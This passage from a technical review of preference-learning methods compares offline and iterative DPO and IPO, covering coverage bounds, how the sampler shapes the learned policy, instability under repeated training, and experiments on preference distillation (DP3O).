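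Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the weaknesses of offline DPO and offline PPO to this lack of exploration. They propose an iterative DPO in which a human or an external reward model judges new responses between rounds of training. An additional policy, the "enhancer", explores with variants of the main policy. Starting from a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model, their method reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2.

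### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues show that on-policy sampling can improve the data it collects even without deliberate exploration. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy generates $n$ pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO trains on this new batch with the original model as the reference.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the parameters of the current policy and those of the target, and let $C(r)$ be the worst feature coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$. Their bound for one round has the form

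$$r_{k+1}^2\;\approx\;\frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $c$ includes the number of features, the reward range and logarithmic terms. A policy closer to the target covers it better, so the same number of labels reduces the error further in the next round.

The table applies this formula to a simplified case with $C(r)=e^r$ and an initial distance of 11.5. The batch is just large enough for the first round to halve the distance.

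| Round | Coverage coefficient before the round | Distance after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 314 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.018 |

If the original model had written all four batches, the bound on the distance would be 2.9. On-policy sampling stops helping after the third round, because coverage is then almost perfect and only the noise in the labels remains.

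The theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy is log-linear in fixed features and can represent the target, and that the target's responses vary in every feature direction. It also assumes that $C(r)$ does not grow too irregularly, a condition that the general upper bound $e^{2r}$ satisfies. The annotator must report the true preferences, since otherwise the policy converges to whatever the annotator prefers.

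The most restrictive condition is that the batch size must exceed a threshold proportional to the initial coverage coefficient. The first batch still comes from the original model, and if it contains none of the responses the target favors, later rounds have no examples of them to build on.

By the lower bound for offline learning, DPO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach a parameter error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial coefficient. On-policy DPO needs about

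$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ is the largest possible initial distance. With $C=100{,}000$, $R=11.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10 million pairs offline and about 470,000 on-policy, leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors. High precision remains expensive, but the cost of precision no longer multiplies the cost of poor coverage.

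If the coverage coefficient grows faster than the square of the distance, developers can save more labels by using large batches at the beginning and end and smaller ones in between. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage and converges in two rounds. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen so that no response's features lie in a poorly tested direction. An earlier algorithm by Xiong and colleagues needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of features, and it recomputes its exploration policy each round. However, finding the fixed distribution for Kim and colleagues' sampler involves searching over every response to every prompt, which isn't possible for long texts.

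### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with a small Pythia model and labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. In each of five rounds, the policy generated two new summaries per prompt. The offline model made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, the on-policy model made large gains in win rate and reward score, while the offline model leveled off early and then got worse.

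The on-policy model also received five times as many labeled pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. A fairer control would train on five batches that all come from the starting model.

On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three on-policy rounds. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes.

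### How the choice of sampler changes the policy

The theory of coverage improvement relies on a fixed target. DPO has one under the Bradley-Terry model, but IPO's target depends on the sampler. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this dependence, mainly for IPO, in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*.

They prove that no fixed sampler works for all possible preferences if IPO is to favor the response that beats every other response head-to-head. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. If the sampler produces all three equally often, B has a win rate of 0.66 and A only 0.51, so IPO favors B. A sampler chosen for these particular preferences can make IPO favor A, but if it produces B and C equally often, it has to produce A at least about 96% of the time.

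The ranking is more stable if preferences get stronger as the gap in quality between two responses grows, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues show that IPO then ranks responses correctly under any sampler, but that sampling better responses more often can make the policy more extreme. In the earlier example, where nine tenths of the sampled responses were gibberish, IPO changed the odds between the two good responses by a factor of only 1.5. If the sampler produces only those two, the factor rises to 55 with the same preferences and $\beta$.

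### When repeated training becomes unstable

To study many rounds of IPO, Chen and colleagues let both the sampler and the reference policy follow the model. A share $\rho$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference in each round is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha=0$ keeps the original reference and $\alpha=1$ replaces it with the latest policy. (They write IPO's regularization as $1/\beta$. The formulas here use $\beta$ as before.)

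The policy can oscillate when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and the original reference and fixed source are uniform. Giving each response a third of the probability is then a stationary point, but an unstable one if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\rho^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

With preferences of 80% and $\beta=0.1$, fully on-policy sampling is unstable even if the reference never changes. As A becomes common, C, the response that most often beats it, wins more comparisons and replaces it, and then B replaces C in the same way. Keeping the on-policy share below 58% makes the stationary point stable. At $\alpha=0.9$, the share has to stay below 25%.

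A sufficient condition for convergence from any starting policy is

$$\alpha+\frac{\rho}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1,$$

where $P$ is the table of preference probabilities and the norm measures how far they are from an even split. In the same example with $\alpha=0$, this guarantees convergence for on-policy shares up to 38%. The norm can grow with the number of responses, so the condition may be very strict for real text.

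Without cycles, the policy can collapse to a single response. The simplest case has two equally likely responses, one of which people prefer 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO with the original reference gives the better response a probability of 73% in every round. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the same 60% preference adds 1 to the log-odds each round, and the other response's probability approaches zero. At $\alpha=0.9$, the better response ends up with a probability of 99.995%.

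This is a reason to keep the original reference, as Xiong and colleagues do. Kim and colleagues make the same argument about REBEL, a method that trains on reward differences and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. In their chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, a small decline in the predicted direction.

Chen and colleagues checked their results by simulating the update formula, without training a language model. They used 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly ordered ones, each with four responses from a human-rated dataset. Oscillation and concentration both increased with $\alpha$ and with $\rho/\beta$. The researchers built the preferences by picking a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses, so the cycles don't show how often one person's preferences are cyclic.

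They find that DPO behaves similarly for general preferences. This result doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, which assumes a single reward function and a fixed reference.

### Fresh samples or a better preference model?

Iterative methods often use no new human labels. The developer fits a preference model to the original comparisons and uses it to judge the new responses, so C's label is only a prediction. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ask why such methods still beat offline DPO, even though processing the same labels through a model can't add information about people's preferences.

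The controlled experiments use single-turn conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with 4,700 training prompts. A seven-billion-parameter reward model serves as the ground truth and relabels the pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. The explicit preference model and the DPO policy start from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint and train with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. In iterative DPO, the policy generates eight responses per prompt, and DPO trains on the two that the preference model ranks best and worst. This process runs for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts.

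The explicit model predicted the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula for the implicit model in this comparison omits $\beta$. If they also left it out when calculating the probabilities, the implicit model's predictions would look far too extreme, but its ranking of responses wouldn't change. In another test, the DPO policy could memorize randomly flipped labels, but the explicit model couldn't. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the explicit model's much smaller output layer, which returns one number per response instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary.

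Their method, DP3O, uses the explicit model in DPO without generating any text. It trains on the original pairs but replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the explicit model's prediction. If annotators preferred A to B in a single comparison and the model predicts a 75% chance of that preference, equal weights give a target of 87.5%, so the best-fitting ratio is finite, whereas DPO's is infinite.

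The table shows the average of each method's win rates against the starting model and against the chosen responses in the dataset, measured with the ground-truth reward model.

| Method | Average win rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only half of the gap. Neither fresh samples nor wider coverage can explain that improvement, because DP3O uses no fresh samples, adds no comparisons, and its loss still does not constrain C's probability. Replacing the explicit teacher with an implicit one gave worse results, which supports the view that the explicit teacher's accuracy matters.

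Experiments with noisy labels show that sampling new responses makes a model worse if the preference model picks the wrong ones. When 30% of the labels were flipped, the average win rate was 59.6% for DP3O and 54.4% for iterative DPO. When 45% were flipped, the win rates fell to 39.9% and 11.3%, respectively.

The chat experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests the opposite. The same explicit reward model labeled the pairs for both offline and on-policy DPO, so its presence can't explain the four-point advantage of on-policy training. Soft labels had a win rate of 36.5% offline, below the 41.3% of ordinary DPO, but reached 44.0% with on-policy samples. The reward model wasn't fitted to the same small set of comparisons, so new samples gave the policy additional information. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the preference model provided no information beyond the original labels.

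To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the source of the responses independently of the source of the labels. The responses could come from the original dataset, new samples from the starting model, or samples from the current policy. For each source, the labels could come from either an explicit or an implicit preference model fitted to the same comparisons. Every condition should use the same number of pairs and the same selection rule, since choosing the best and worst of eight responses may help by itself. If coverage matters, training on the current policy's samples should give better results than training on the starting model's samples with the same labeler. If the preference model matters more, changing the labeler should make a larger difference than changing the source of the responses.

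A further test could remove one kind of response from the original data, such as long answers, and have the ground-truth reward model label the new samples. If coverage explains the advantage of on-policy sampling over DP3O, that advantage should grow most on prompts where the best response is of the removed kind.
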